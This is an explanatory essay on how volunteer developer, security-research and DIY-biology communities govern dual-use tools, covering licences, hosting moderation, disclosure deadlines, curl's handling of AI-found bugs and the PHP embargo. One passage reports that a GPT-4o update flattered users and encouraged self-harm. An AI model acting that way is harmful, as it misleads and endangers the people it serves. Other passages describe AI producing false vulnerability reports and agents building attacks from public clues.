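# How hobbyist developer communities govern dual-use AI tools from within

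## Who governs a shared tool, and by what means

Volunteers write much of the software people use to generate images, swap faces in video or run a chatbot on a home computer. They publish it for anyone to copy and answer questions about it in forums and chat rooms. Some of these tools also make serious harm easier, and the volunteers cannot take a tool back once other people have copies. They can still practice self-governance, in which the community's members, rather than a state or a company, make and enforce the rules. The problem is older than AI. Researchers who find flaws in other people's software have argued for decades over when to publish them, and amateur biologists have written codes of ethics for work outside universities and companies.

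### The people and the things they share

A dual-use tool has substantial legitimate uses but also makes some serious harm easier. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) gives the example of the Metasploit Framework, a computer security tool that packages ways to exploit known weaknesses in computer systems. Testers use it to check whether a client's network is open to attack, and intruders can use it to break into other people's networks. In AI, the usual example is a face-swapping program, which can be used for satire or to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines NCII as sexual photos or videos of a person created or distributed without their consent. A pornographic video with an actress's face swapped in without her consent therefore counts, even if its maker never shows it to anyone.

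A hobbyist developer community is a group of people who build, test and support shared software or models mainly outside paid employment, with no employer directing the project. One example is the people who write code for a free face-swapping program, test it and answer beginners' questions. It is not always clear who belongs to such a community. *Code as Content* (Cheng, 2025) points out that someone who tests a program and finds no bugs has nothing to report but may well feel like a member. Contributors to open-source projects mostly earn reputation instead of money, so they have some reason to care what other members think of them.

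A maintainer, such as Lasse Collin of the widely used compression library xz, has the right to change a project's official version and moderate its channels. In some projects a single maintainer makes the final decision, while in others the established contributors vote or talk until they reach consensus. Often nobody has written down which method applies. Cheng cites a 2018 study which found that about three quarters of the 25 most popular open-source projects on GitHub gave no explicit information on how they made decisions. A dispute over misuse may therefore be the first time a project has to work out who decides.

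A host is a company whose site stores and distributes the code or models. GitHub, owned by Microsoft, is the largest for code. Hugging Face is the nearest equivalent for AI models, and Civitai specialises in models that generate images. A fork is an independent copy of a project that others develop under their own rules. For example, if the maintainers of an image generator add a filter, users who dislike it can copy the project and continue developing it without the filter under another name.

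Open weights are model weights that the developer has published. Weights are the numbers a model has learned from data, and they determine what it produces. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with open weights, as hobbyists do with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Freedom 0 and the copy that nobody can recall

Many of these communities inherited their idea of fairness from the free-software movement. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* defines a program as free if its users have the freedom to run it as they wish, for any purpose (freedom 0), to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. Under freedom 0, developers cannot impose their own purposes on users. The freedom to pass on changed versions gives users a right to fork the program, so a maintainer who objects to a fork cannot claim that it breaks the rules.

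Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, defends freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He accepts that laws against crimes such as fraud still apply to people who use free software, but he objects to developers adding prohibitions of their own through the licence. He argues that a ban on torture would fail, because courts enforce licences and a state that tortures will find a way round its own courts. Bans on private activities would stretch copyright law in a dangerous direction. Bans would also multiply, since people disagree about meat, war and much else, until anyone assembling a system from hundreds of components had to check hundreds of lists of forbidden purposes. Stallman also objects on principle that developers should have no more power over how people use their programs than a pen maker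 has over what people write.

Stallman's torture argument has little bearing on the harm that most troubles AI hobbyists. When an anonymous person makes sexual images of a classmate, the state may be quite willing to act, but it has to find out who did it. His pen comparison also gets weaker as a tool gets narrower, because hardly anyone buys a pen for one abusive use. Stallman does leave developers a lot of discretion, since they choose which functions to write and have no duty to write one that lends itself to something they disapprove of.

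The Free Software Foundation does not count a program as free if its developer can revoke the licence from users who have done nothing wrong, so the developer of a free program has no legal way to recall it from them. Recall also fails technically, because most programmers today use version-control systems in which each developer's computer holds its own copy of the project. Cheng notes that if a server dies, any of these copies can restore it. The copies also keep working if the official one is deleted.

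A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. People who lack the skill to alter a model can also misuse one that someone else has modified, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a single modified version can reach many users once it is in circulation. According to Casper and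 colleagues, modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Withdrawing a model still has some effect. Casper and colleagues grant that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it, and the very largest models need expertise that few individuals have. But the need for expertise gives little protection in hobbyist communities, whose image models often run on an ordinary gaming computer.

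### Six means of control

The people around a shared tool have roughly six ways to discourage a use they object to. They run here from weakest to strongest.

| Means | Who can use it | What a determined user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Anyone, though maintainers carry most weight | Ignore it |
| Refusal of help | Maintainers, moderators, any member who answers questions | Work alone or find help elsewhere |
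| Filter in the official version | Maintainers | Turn to a version without it |
| Licence terms | The copyright holder | Break them and hope to stay unidentified |
| Gate on downloads | The model's author, if the host offers gates | Agree in bad faith, or get a copy from someone else |
| Removal by the host | The host | Use a saved copy or another site |

A statement about how a tool should be used is easy to write, but a large minority of projects lack even a README, the introductory file where newcomers would expect to find one. *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024) reports that about 56% of GitHub's public projects, excluding forks, had a README and about 0.3% had a code of conduct. Both files are probably more common in active communities, since GitHub also holds millions of abandoned experiments and school exercises. A code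 of conduct deals with how people take part in a project, though, and may not cover what they do with the program afterwards.

Developers can withhold help from people who misuse their tool. David Gray Widder, who interviewed the developers of a face-swapping tool, described this practice in *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (Stack Overflow, 2022). The developers felt their licence gave them no power to forbid pornographic use, so they refused to support people making non-consensual pornography and banned them from the project's forums and chat rooms, knowing they could still use the software. Refusing help presumably hurts beginners most, because experienced programmers seldom need to ask for it.

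A built-in filter is compatible with Freedom 0. The Free Software Foundation reasons that a program that rejects certain inputs is merely less useful, since users remain free to change it and share the changed version. Casper and colleagues say such filters are trivial to disable for anyone who has the model itself. They see more promise in keeping dangerous material out of the training data, at least for technical knowledge such as biology relevant to weapons. Only those who train a model from scratch can do this, and most hobbyists adapt a model that someone else trained.

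Licences are hard to rank because their effect depends partly on who is using the tool. A prohibition in a licence is probably weaker than a filter against an anonymous individual, since a filter at least takes some effort to bypass. But Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leader of the Ethical Source Movement, which promotes licences that forbid harmful uses, told Widder that corporations and their lawyers care very much about what a licence says. Hosts can also help enforce licences. Hugging Face, for example, lists breach of an applicable licence among its grounds for restricting material.

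A gate requires users to accept terms, share contact details or wait for approval before downloading. Hugging Face lets authors add gates but does not itself verify the contact details, and Gorwa and Veale suspect that some gates are more for show than for prevention. Hosts have the strongest means of control, but also gentler ones. Before disabling a project, GitHub can leave it out of recommendations, require visitors to log in, show them a warning page or block the project in particular countries.

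### Why code is harder to moderate than posts

Tucker and colleagues explain why GitHub prefers the gentler measures. They present the company's own view, and the company has an interest in keeping projects online, but the technical points hold regardless. Programs depend on other programs, so removing one small component can break software whose developers have never heard of the dispute, whereas deleting a post on a social network leaves other posts working. GitHub's moderators also cannot edit a file or delete an offending line, because that would treat the code as GitHub's property and might break it for other users. They therefore act on whole projects.

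A hosting platform can do serious harm by removing a tool mistakenly. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America sent GitHub a legal demand to remove youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading online video. GitHub complied, and developers protested that people used the program for archiving, journalism and accessibility. GitHub restored it after lawyers for the project's maintainers explained how it worked, and now gives every claim of that type a legal and technical review.

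Models are also harder to assess than ordinary code. Cheng observes that programmers can get a good sense of what code will do by reading it, whereas a model's outputs are hard to trace and sometimes unpredictable. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a host might judge a model: what its author intended, what misuse has come to light, and what people are likely to do with it. Intention is the easiest to check, since authors usually describe their models, but also the easiest to disguise. To use the other two grounds, a host has to monitor events outside its own site or predict them.

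### Three sources of a rule

A rule against misuse can come from the community, the host, or outside pressure from the law, payment firms, advertisers, investors or the press. The source matters because a rule adopted under threat may lapse once the threat ends, while one that members chose themselves may survive a change of host. Gorwa and Veale conclude from the history of earlier internet platforms that legal and commercial pressure and political scrutiny have generally driven the meaningful changes in how companies moderate.

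Removal by a host falls between the other two. The host's paid staff decide, under rules that protect a business, and members of the affected project may have no vote. But hosts for developers consult their users more than social networks do. GitHub gives users 30 days to comment on material changes to its terms. Developers had a say on two of its rules, though GitHub made the final decision on both. In 2021 it narrowed a draft rule on code that exploits security flaws after researchers objected, and in 2024 it answered questions about a new rule on deepfake tools without changing the text.

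A company that hosts a project sometimes suspends it in an emergency, then returns control to the maintainer. In March 2024 an engineer found that someone using a probably invented name had gained the trust of xz's maintainer, Lasse Collin, and planted a backdoor in the library. GitHub disabled the project and blocked the accounts of both Collin and the attacker, who had become a co-maintainer. Once it was clear that Collin had no part in the attack, GitHub unblocked him and let him decide whether to restore the code.

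In practice, a rule can have more than one source. A maintainer may ban pornographic requests out of conviction, fear that the host will remove the project, or both, and will not always say which. A rule that appears a week after a payment firm's ultimatum is probably at least partly a response to it. Knowing who drafted the rule and who had the power to reject it also helps identify its source.

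### Four tests of effectiveness

Four questions apply to every community: whether it adopted a norm, whether members comply, whether anyone sanctions those who break it, and whether the harm decreases or only moves elsewhere. Displacement is the movement of a banned tool or its users to another place.

Evidence is strongest on what a community's norms are, weaker on whether members comply, and weakest on whether violations are punished. Norms usually leave a dated record, such as a forum rule or a change to the README. Compliance is visible only where members post or upload, and someone who follows the rules on the forum may not follow them in private. Bans and deleted threads prove that sanctions exist, but their absence could mean either that nobody breaks the rules or that nobody checks.

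Widder suggests thinking about harm in probabilities, as security engineers do. No measure stops every abuse, but one that makes some abuses less likely, less convenient or more costly still helps. This seems the right standard, and one that is fair to volunteers. It is difficult to apply, however, because developers of an open-weight model can't see how it is used once they release it, and outside researchers have trouble tracking where it spreads. If downloads fall on one site after a ban, the harm may have fallen too, or users may have gone elsewhere. Researchers can distinguish the two only with a count that includes the other sites.

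## Security researchers and the disclosure of software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to steal data or take over a computer. Like a dual-use tool, a written description of a vulnerability can help or harm. The program's maintainers need it to write a fix, but attackers can use it to break in, and nobody can take it back after publication. Security researchers, many of them amateurs, had to decide what to publish and when. They settled on coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The results are easier to count than those of most developer norms because reports and fixes are dated.

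### From secrecy to a 90-day limit

A researcher who wants to avoid helping attackers can report a flaw only to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software, and wait for a fix. But the vendor may not hurry, since fixes cost money and customers cannot complain about a flaw they have never heard of. Google's researchers let vendors set the timing for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). That experience led to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's own software and other companies'.

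The opposite course is full disclosure, in which the researcher publishes everything at once, as many did on the Bugtraq mailing list. This puts great pressure on the vendor, but attackers learn of the flaw before users have a fix. Compromises followed in 2000, when a researcher using the name Rain Forest Puppy issued a disclosure policy and CERT, which coordinates reports between researchers and vendors, adopted a fixed waiting period. By the time Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90-day limit to the rest of the company, Yahoo had a 90-day policy and ZDI, a programme that buys reports of flaws, had a 120-day policy. Google argued that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so skilled attackers often already know about a flaw that Google's researchers find in an important product. If that is right, keeping flaws secret protects users less than it seems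 to.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, describes the bargain from the maintainers' side in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026). He recalls telling new colleagues that they could ignore any suggestion or bug report from the public except a vulnerability report. Someone who reported a vulnerability was giving them a valuable finding and keeping it quiet while they worked on a fix, so they owed that person a quick reply, an investigation, regular updates and public credit. No contract required any of this, but Valsorda thought maintainers who ignored such a report should be ashamed, because they were showing users that they did not care about users' security.

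Project Zero has revised its deadline several times, mostly in response to practical problems. Early in 2015, shortly after publishing flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, it added a 14-day grace period and stopped counting weekends and public holidays (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). In one case, a vendor's regular monthly update was due two days after the deadline. The 2020 revision made publication at 90 days the default (ITPro, *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*). A year later, Project Zero added 30 days for users to install a fix before it published the details (ITPro, *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*).

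The July 2025 revision addresses a delay between companies. When a chip maker fixes a flaw in its driver, the software that runs the chip, phone owners remain exposed until phone makers add the fix to their own updates. Willis (2025), announcing the change for Project Zero, called this delay the "upstream patch gap". Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publicly names the vendor and product and gives the report date and deadline, but withholds all technical details. A phone maker can then ask its supplier about a fix it might not otherwise have known to expect. Willis acknowledged that vendors with no such downstream customers would get unwelcome attention for problems only they could solve, but said they accounted for a minority of Project Zero's reports.

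### One flaw from report to publication

On 30 October 2026, Google Project Zero reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, code that programs on a Mac share. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* publicly lists the product, the report date and a deadline of 28 January 2027. Project Zero's policy sets the rest of the schedule.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 October 2026 | Project Zero privately sends Apple a detailed technical description |
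| About 7 | 6 November | By now the flaw is on the public list, without details |
| 90 | 28 January 2027 | Project Zero publishes the description if Apple has neither shipped a fix nor promised one within 14 days |
| 104 | 11 February | The grace period ends |
| 120 | 27 February | Project Zero publishes at the latest, if Apple met the deadline or used the grace period |

Suppose Apple ships a fix on 10 December. Project Zero would wait 30 days and publish on 9 January, by which time many users should have installed the update. If Apple ships on 28 January, the last permitted day, its users still get 30 days. A fix on the last day of the grace period would leave them 16 days. If Apple has neither shipped nor promised a fix by the end of 28 January, Project Zero publishes the description at once, with a label showing that Apple exceeded the deadline.

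Apple gets a free report and up to 90 days to fix the flaw before Project Zero publishes it. Project Zero's researchers will often suggest a fix and check that it works. They get a safer product and the right to publish their research, which helps other people look for similar flaws. Apple cannot gain time by denying the problem, because Project Zero publishes immediately if a vendor says it will not fix a flaw. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* shortens the deadline to seven days, with a three-day grace period, if attackers are already using the flaw against people.

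Project Zero argues that publishing a flaw that has no fix makes little difference to attackers in the short term, though it seems to punish users for the vendor's delay. An attack usually needs several flaws in combination, and a typical report covers one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in, and a fix usually arrives soon after a missed deadline. This argument depends on attacks being hard to build from a description, which was a safer assumption before AI models could do much of the building.

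### How often vendors meet the deadline

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had given vendors 90 days to fix each of 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a fix. It therefore reports that vendors fixed 95.5% on time. For the 1,927 flaws since February 2015, when the grace period began, the figure is 96.9%.

The higher figure counts fixes in the grace period as on time. Vendors fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 flaws within 90 days, or about 85%, and another 238 in the next 14 days. The other 60 went public with no fix. Subtracting these totals from the overall ones leaves 204 flaws from before the grace rule. Project Zero published 35 of those unfixed, so vendors met the deadline for about 83%. The share of flaws fixed within 90 days therefore hardly changed. The grace period seems to have helped users mainly by delaying the publication of flaws that vendors were about to fix.

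The deadline's own effect on the speed of fixes is harder to measure. Project Zero says that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Both claims compare a vendor with its own past, and vendors may have improved for other reasons in those years, such as larger security teams. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those from people who set no deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from delaying fixes for other flaws, some of which could have been more serious.

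The threat is credible, since Project Zero had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. These included Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design, for which it waited 216 days. The team's independence is less certain. Commenters on Schneier's post *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) said that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in a competitor's product, but also that half of the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products. The second point eases the worry about favouritism, though a company that polices its rivals will probably always attract some suspicion.

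### Whether to publish attack code

Researchers often write a proof of concept, a short program that triggers a flaw to show it is real. Publishing one is riskier than describing the flaw, because a criminal may be able to adapt the program. Project Zero publishes such code anyway. It accepts that attackers may quickly reuse a complete attack, but says that nearly all of its own examples would need substantial further work before attackers could use them. Defenders can use the code to judge how urgent an update is, test whether a fix works and recognise an attack in progress. Project Zero also worries that people who develop attacks increasingly have reasons to keep their methods secret, which would leave defenders learning from old examples.

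This reasoning better supports publishing a partial demonstration a month after a fix than publishing a finished attack while most users are still exposed. GitHub had to make this distinction in March 2021, when it removed attack code for a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, an email server. Microsoft owns GitHub and makes Exchange, so GitHub had an interest in the outcome. Researchers protested, and the dispute led to GitHub's rule on exploit code, which GitHub narrowed at their urging. GitHub later took a similar approach to deepfake tools.

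### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

Coordinated disclosure relies on maintainers reading reports from strangers. This was manageable when finding a flaw took skill and writing a convincing report took time, but chatbots made it easy to produce convincing reports, including reports of flaws that did not exist.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project handled security reports before the heaviest influx. Researchers submitted them privately through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, and seven experienced maintainers assessed them. Three or four reports arrived each week, and someone usually replied within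 an hour. Most did not identify a real security problem. When one did, the maintainers worked with the researcher to agree how serious the flaw was and to write a first fix.

The project also ran a bug bounty, which paid people for valid reports. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, has described how Stenberg tried to discourage false reports as they multiplied in 2025. He first added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

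These ordinary sanctions of a volunteer community work poorly on outsiders. A regular contributor has a reputation to protect, but someone who submits fifty machine-written reports in the hope of one payment loses nothing by discarding an account. Stenberg could not keep these reporters out, but he could stop offering them money, and curl shut down the bounty on 1 February 2026 (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026).

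### Accurate reports, and too many of them

The false reports soon stopped, although the end of the bounty may not have been the main reason, since AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg wrote that false reports had been practically gone since spring. Curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent, and most were accurate. Many included a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce.

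Accurate reports proved harder to manage than false ones, because maintainers cannot just close them. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said that reports in May were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024 and twice that of 2025, or more than one a day. He then announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the maintainers would accept no vulnerability reports in July, by form or by email, and would delay the next release by two weeks to catch up. Such a closure would have been a disgrace under the bargain that Valsorda used to teach.

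The respite ended when about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days after it, as Stenberg told subscribers in his weekly message, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). In response, curl's security team has asked researchers since 26 October to post flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so curl has given up the private stage of coordinated disclosure for the great majority of the reports it receives.

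*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) gives Stenberg's reasons for handling minor flaws in public. More people can share the work on each report, although the work itself is not reduced. Whenever curl announced a batch of fixes, researchers with AI tools searched them for omissions and similar mistakes, and he would rather have that scrutiny before a release than after it. He admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Critics suggested that researchers might also post a serious flaw in public by mistake. Stenberg thinks this unlikely, because researchers almost never understate what they have found.

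Some of curl's users have urged him to ignore AI-assisted reports. He answers that a flaw is just as dangerous when a machine finds it, and that some maintainers have paying customers who expect secure releases. The project also cannot dismiss every minor flaw. If it refuses to list a genuine one in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it. The maintainers are therefore not completely free to set their own rules, though no host or payment firm pushed them into the October change.

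Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, offers open-source projects a free service that scans their code for vulnerabilities. Curl joined it, and on 5 November received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The results appear in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| Curl's verdict | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
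| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed change that would have created the flaw it warned of | 1 |

Forty-one of the 45 reports pointed to something worth fixing, but only five were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the reports, against about 43% of other vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because curl had become stricter about what it called a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were good but used the word far too readily. Many described combinations of settings that no user had ever tried. Nearly two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still outstanding, and he was wondering whether to stay in the programme.

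Companies can do more of the sorting before they contact anyone. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six open-source projects. This moves much of the work to the companies that run the models, but it does not address reports from independent researchers with their own models, which were most of curl's problem.

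### Whether secrecy still protects anyone

By June 2026 Valsorda had given up the rule he used to teach. He argued that AI models were now as good as almost any security researcher and that both maintainers and attackers could run them. A stranger's report was therefore much less useful, since a maintainer could get a similar list from a model and would still have to sort through it. Keeping a flaw private also helped less, because attackers could use a model to look for it themselves. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy added a concern particular to open source, reported in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack, and projects that develop in public leave many clues. Project Zero had long held that publishing a fix in source code amounts to disclosing the flaw, and AI shortens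 the time an attacker needs to study the fix.

In October two flaws in PHP tested these arguments. PHP is a free programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites, and the flaws could let attackers run their own code on a site's server. The fullest account, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), draws on a statement by the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language. An outside audit had pointed to one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, since each option risked breaking other software and nobody had yet shown that the flaw allowed a serious attack. Work stalled and restarted for months.

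On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported both flaws and made their full impact clear. Calif had found one of them with an OpenAI model, through a programme described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, and the security firm Wiz found both independently. Fixing them became the security team's top priority. The maintainers gave an early copy of the fix to distributors, the companies that package PHP for their own customers. The distributors received it under an embargo, a promise to say and release nothing before an agreed time.

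The embargo held for about ten weeks and failed in the last three days. Rumours appeared on social media on 19 October. Calif then accidentally published a video of its demonstration. The video kept circulating after Calif deleted it, and it helped other people develop attacks. The foundation moved its announcement forward by a day, to 21 October. Early that morning Chainguard, one of the distributors, released software containing the fix before anyone else could, which let attackers study the fix while other users had nothing to install.

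Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks already under way justified the early release. Eric L. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes those reports and argues that Chainguard made the wrong decision. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix, but the foundation examined several attack programs circulating on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked. Both accounts may be right, since an attempt can fail. Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, the early release protected Chainguard's customers at some risk to everyone else.

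The case supports Valsorda in one respect, because several teams found the same flaws in the same year and it would have been rash to count on attackers missing them for long. But mass attacks did not begin until shortly after the patches came out, so ten weeks of secrecy probably protected a great many websites. The secrecy also gave the maintainers time for a repair they had failed to agree on since 2024.

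*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage procedure that OpenAI drew up from the experience. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then warn the organisations best placed to protect others. Next they bring in governments, tell more organisations once the plans are settled, and keep helping users after the release. The maintainers make the final decision on who is told early. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent choices about whom to include. Chainguard's release was this kind of leak. But because PHP is so widely used, releasing the fix without warning any hosting companies might have done more damage than the leak did.

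Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the company's 90-day limit on keeping software flaws secret. From 1 January 2027, vendors will have 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. The company argues that 90 days made sense when a flaw could stay private for months, but that it increasingly sees other people find the same flaws. Models can also help write the fixes. Anthropic will keep its seven-day limit for flaws under attack and allow more time where a fix is unusually hard to deploy or requires a change to a technical standard.

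The PHP maintainers took 71 days from Calif's report to release a fix. Under a 30-day limit, the flaws would have become public on 10 September, almost six weeks before the fix, unless the researchers had agreed to an exception. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not publish some serious flaws when the old 90-day limit passed, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days. Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat, a company that distributes open-source software, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not displace a process that depends on people and trust.

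Shorter limits also add to the load on maintainers who are already behind. Anthropic promises to send a proposed fix where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project many findings. It also exempts AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from the scanner that curl joined. A few of the proposed fixes that curl received were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix by hand.

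## Amateur biologists and their codes of ethics

Security researchers can enforce a disclosure deadline by publishing the vulnerability when the deadline passes. Amateur biologists also handle knowledge that could help someone do harm, but the codes of ethics they wrote carry no penalties. Their safety record has still been good, though people disagree about how much the codes contributed to it.

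### Who the amateurs are and why they worried the authorities

Do-it-yourself biology, or DIYbio, is biology done outside universities and companies by artists, students, hobbyists and quite a few trained scientists in their spare time. *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) describes how it grew. In the late 2000s, Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell started DIYbio.org, a message board where they announced evenings in bars for small groups to extract DNA from strawberries. After the 2008 recession, shrinking biotechnology companies sold used equipment on eBay at prices amateurs could afford. People who had been experimenting in kitchens and garages began pooling their money to rent shared space.

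These shared spaces became known as community laboratories. Genspace in Brooklyn was the first, and BioCurious in Sunnyvale, California, followed. In 2013, members paid roughly $85 to $100 a month for a place to work and informal teaching from other members. The laboratories sold classes to the public that year as well. Most allow only work at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest of four levels of laboratory precaution, which is for organisms that do not normally make healthy people ill.

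The authorities had reasons to worry. In 2002 a geneticist at Stony Brook University showed that poliovirus could be recreated from synthetic DNA, and in 2008 a congressional commission predicted a bioterrorist attack on the United States by 2013. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) recounts that FBI agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 on suspicion that they held dangerous chemicals. From 2009 the bureau sent observers to amateurs' meetings. In 2010 Bobe joked that 30% of DIYbio's mailing list were spammers and the other 70% were law-enforcement officials. That year a presidential commission on bioethics recommended no new regulation but worried that amateurs worked without the norms and procedures of an institution. The Harvard geneticist George Church went further and proposed licensing them.

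### Two congresses and two codes

DIYbio.org held two congresses in 2011 to write a code of ethics. According to its page *Codes*, delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics in May, and members of six North American groups met in San Francisco in July. The San Francisco agenda, given in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *DIYbio Continental Congress 2011* (2011), began with presentations by each group and a talk on the purpose of codes, followed by drafting sessions in the afternoon.

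The members wrote the codes themselves, but with some outside prompting. The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, convened the meetings with DIYbio.org, and everyone involved knew that the FBI was interested. The promise to use biotechnology peacefully was probably meant partly for outsiders. The delegates also did not speak for everyone. In a complaint dated 13 July 2011 on diyhpl.us (2011), one writer objected that the meeting was far too private and did not represent the online community, which the writer considered the main one. The writer thought it made sense for each laboratory to have its own guidelines, but did not accept that a few delegates could write a statement for all of DIYbio.

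The page *DIYbio Code of Ethics* reproduces both texts. The North American code has seven clauses and the European code has ten.

| Clause | North American code | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Promote citizen science and decentralized access to biotechnology | Identical |
| Transparency | Share ideas, knowledge and data | Also share results |
| Education | Engage the public about biology, biotechnology and "their possibilities" | Help educate the public about biotechnology's "benefits and implications" |
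| Safety | "Adopt safe practices" | Identical |
| Peaceful purposes | Biotechnology "should" serve only peaceful purposes | Biotechnology "must" serve only peaceful purposes |
| Environment | Respect the environment | No separate clause |
| Tinkering | Tinkering leads to insight, and insight to innovation | None |
| Modesty | None | Know that you don't know everything |
| Community | None | Listen carefully to concerns and respond honestly |
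| Respect | None | Respect humans and all living systems |
| Responsibility | None | Recognize how complex living systems are, and our responsibility towards them |
| Accountability | None | Remain accountable for your actions and for upholding the code |

The five shared clauses are nearly the same. The remaining European clauses mostly concern restraint and answering to other people, while the American ones include a clause in praise of experimenting. The difference between "should" and "must" matters less because neither code penalizes violations or names a body to hear complaints. Neither defines safe practice or requires members to report a dangerous experiment. The European clause on accountability does not specify to whom members are accountable. People could also take up biology at home without signing anything, so there was no membership to expel them from.

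The codes also avoid the question of when a possible danger is a reason not to do an experiment. The precautionary principle allows people to restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. In the *Biopunk Manifesto* of 2010, which *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* discusses, Meredith Patterson accepted that biopunks must take responsibility for their research but rejected this principle as a paternalistic way of silencing researchers. Some amateurs would probably have rejected a code with a rule on this point.

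DIYbio.org has never formally revised either draft and invites groups to adapt them. Open bioLab Graz (2019), an Austrian community laboratory, based its own code on both. Sc2.0 (2013), a professional project to build a synthetic yeast genome, cited them in its ethics agreement. In 2019 the Global Community Bio Summit, an international meeting of community biologists, adopted a new document of twelve principles phrased as questions. One was how members would hold each other accountable, which the 2011 drafts had left unanswered.

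### Who enforces the rules in practice

Community laboratories do most of the enforcing because they control the benches and equipment that amateurs need. Grushkin and colleagues report that the directors of Genspace assessed every new member and project for safety, and consulted a committee of professors and biosafety officers when a project was beyond their expertise. In most laboratories, the directors also approved the materials that members bought, brought in or took away.

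BioCurious has the most detailed rules on record. Members must submit their protocols to a safety group and say in advance what reagents they will bring. They may not take samples from people, inject anyone, or remove genetically modified material from the laboratory where it was made. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* adds that everyone who works in the wet laboratory takes a safety orientation, whatever their education. A committee can approve, change or reject requests to work with organisms not on an approved list. Practice varies between laboratories, and Mehlman and colleagues mention one in Berkeley that permits work at Biosafety Level 2, where the hazards are moderate.

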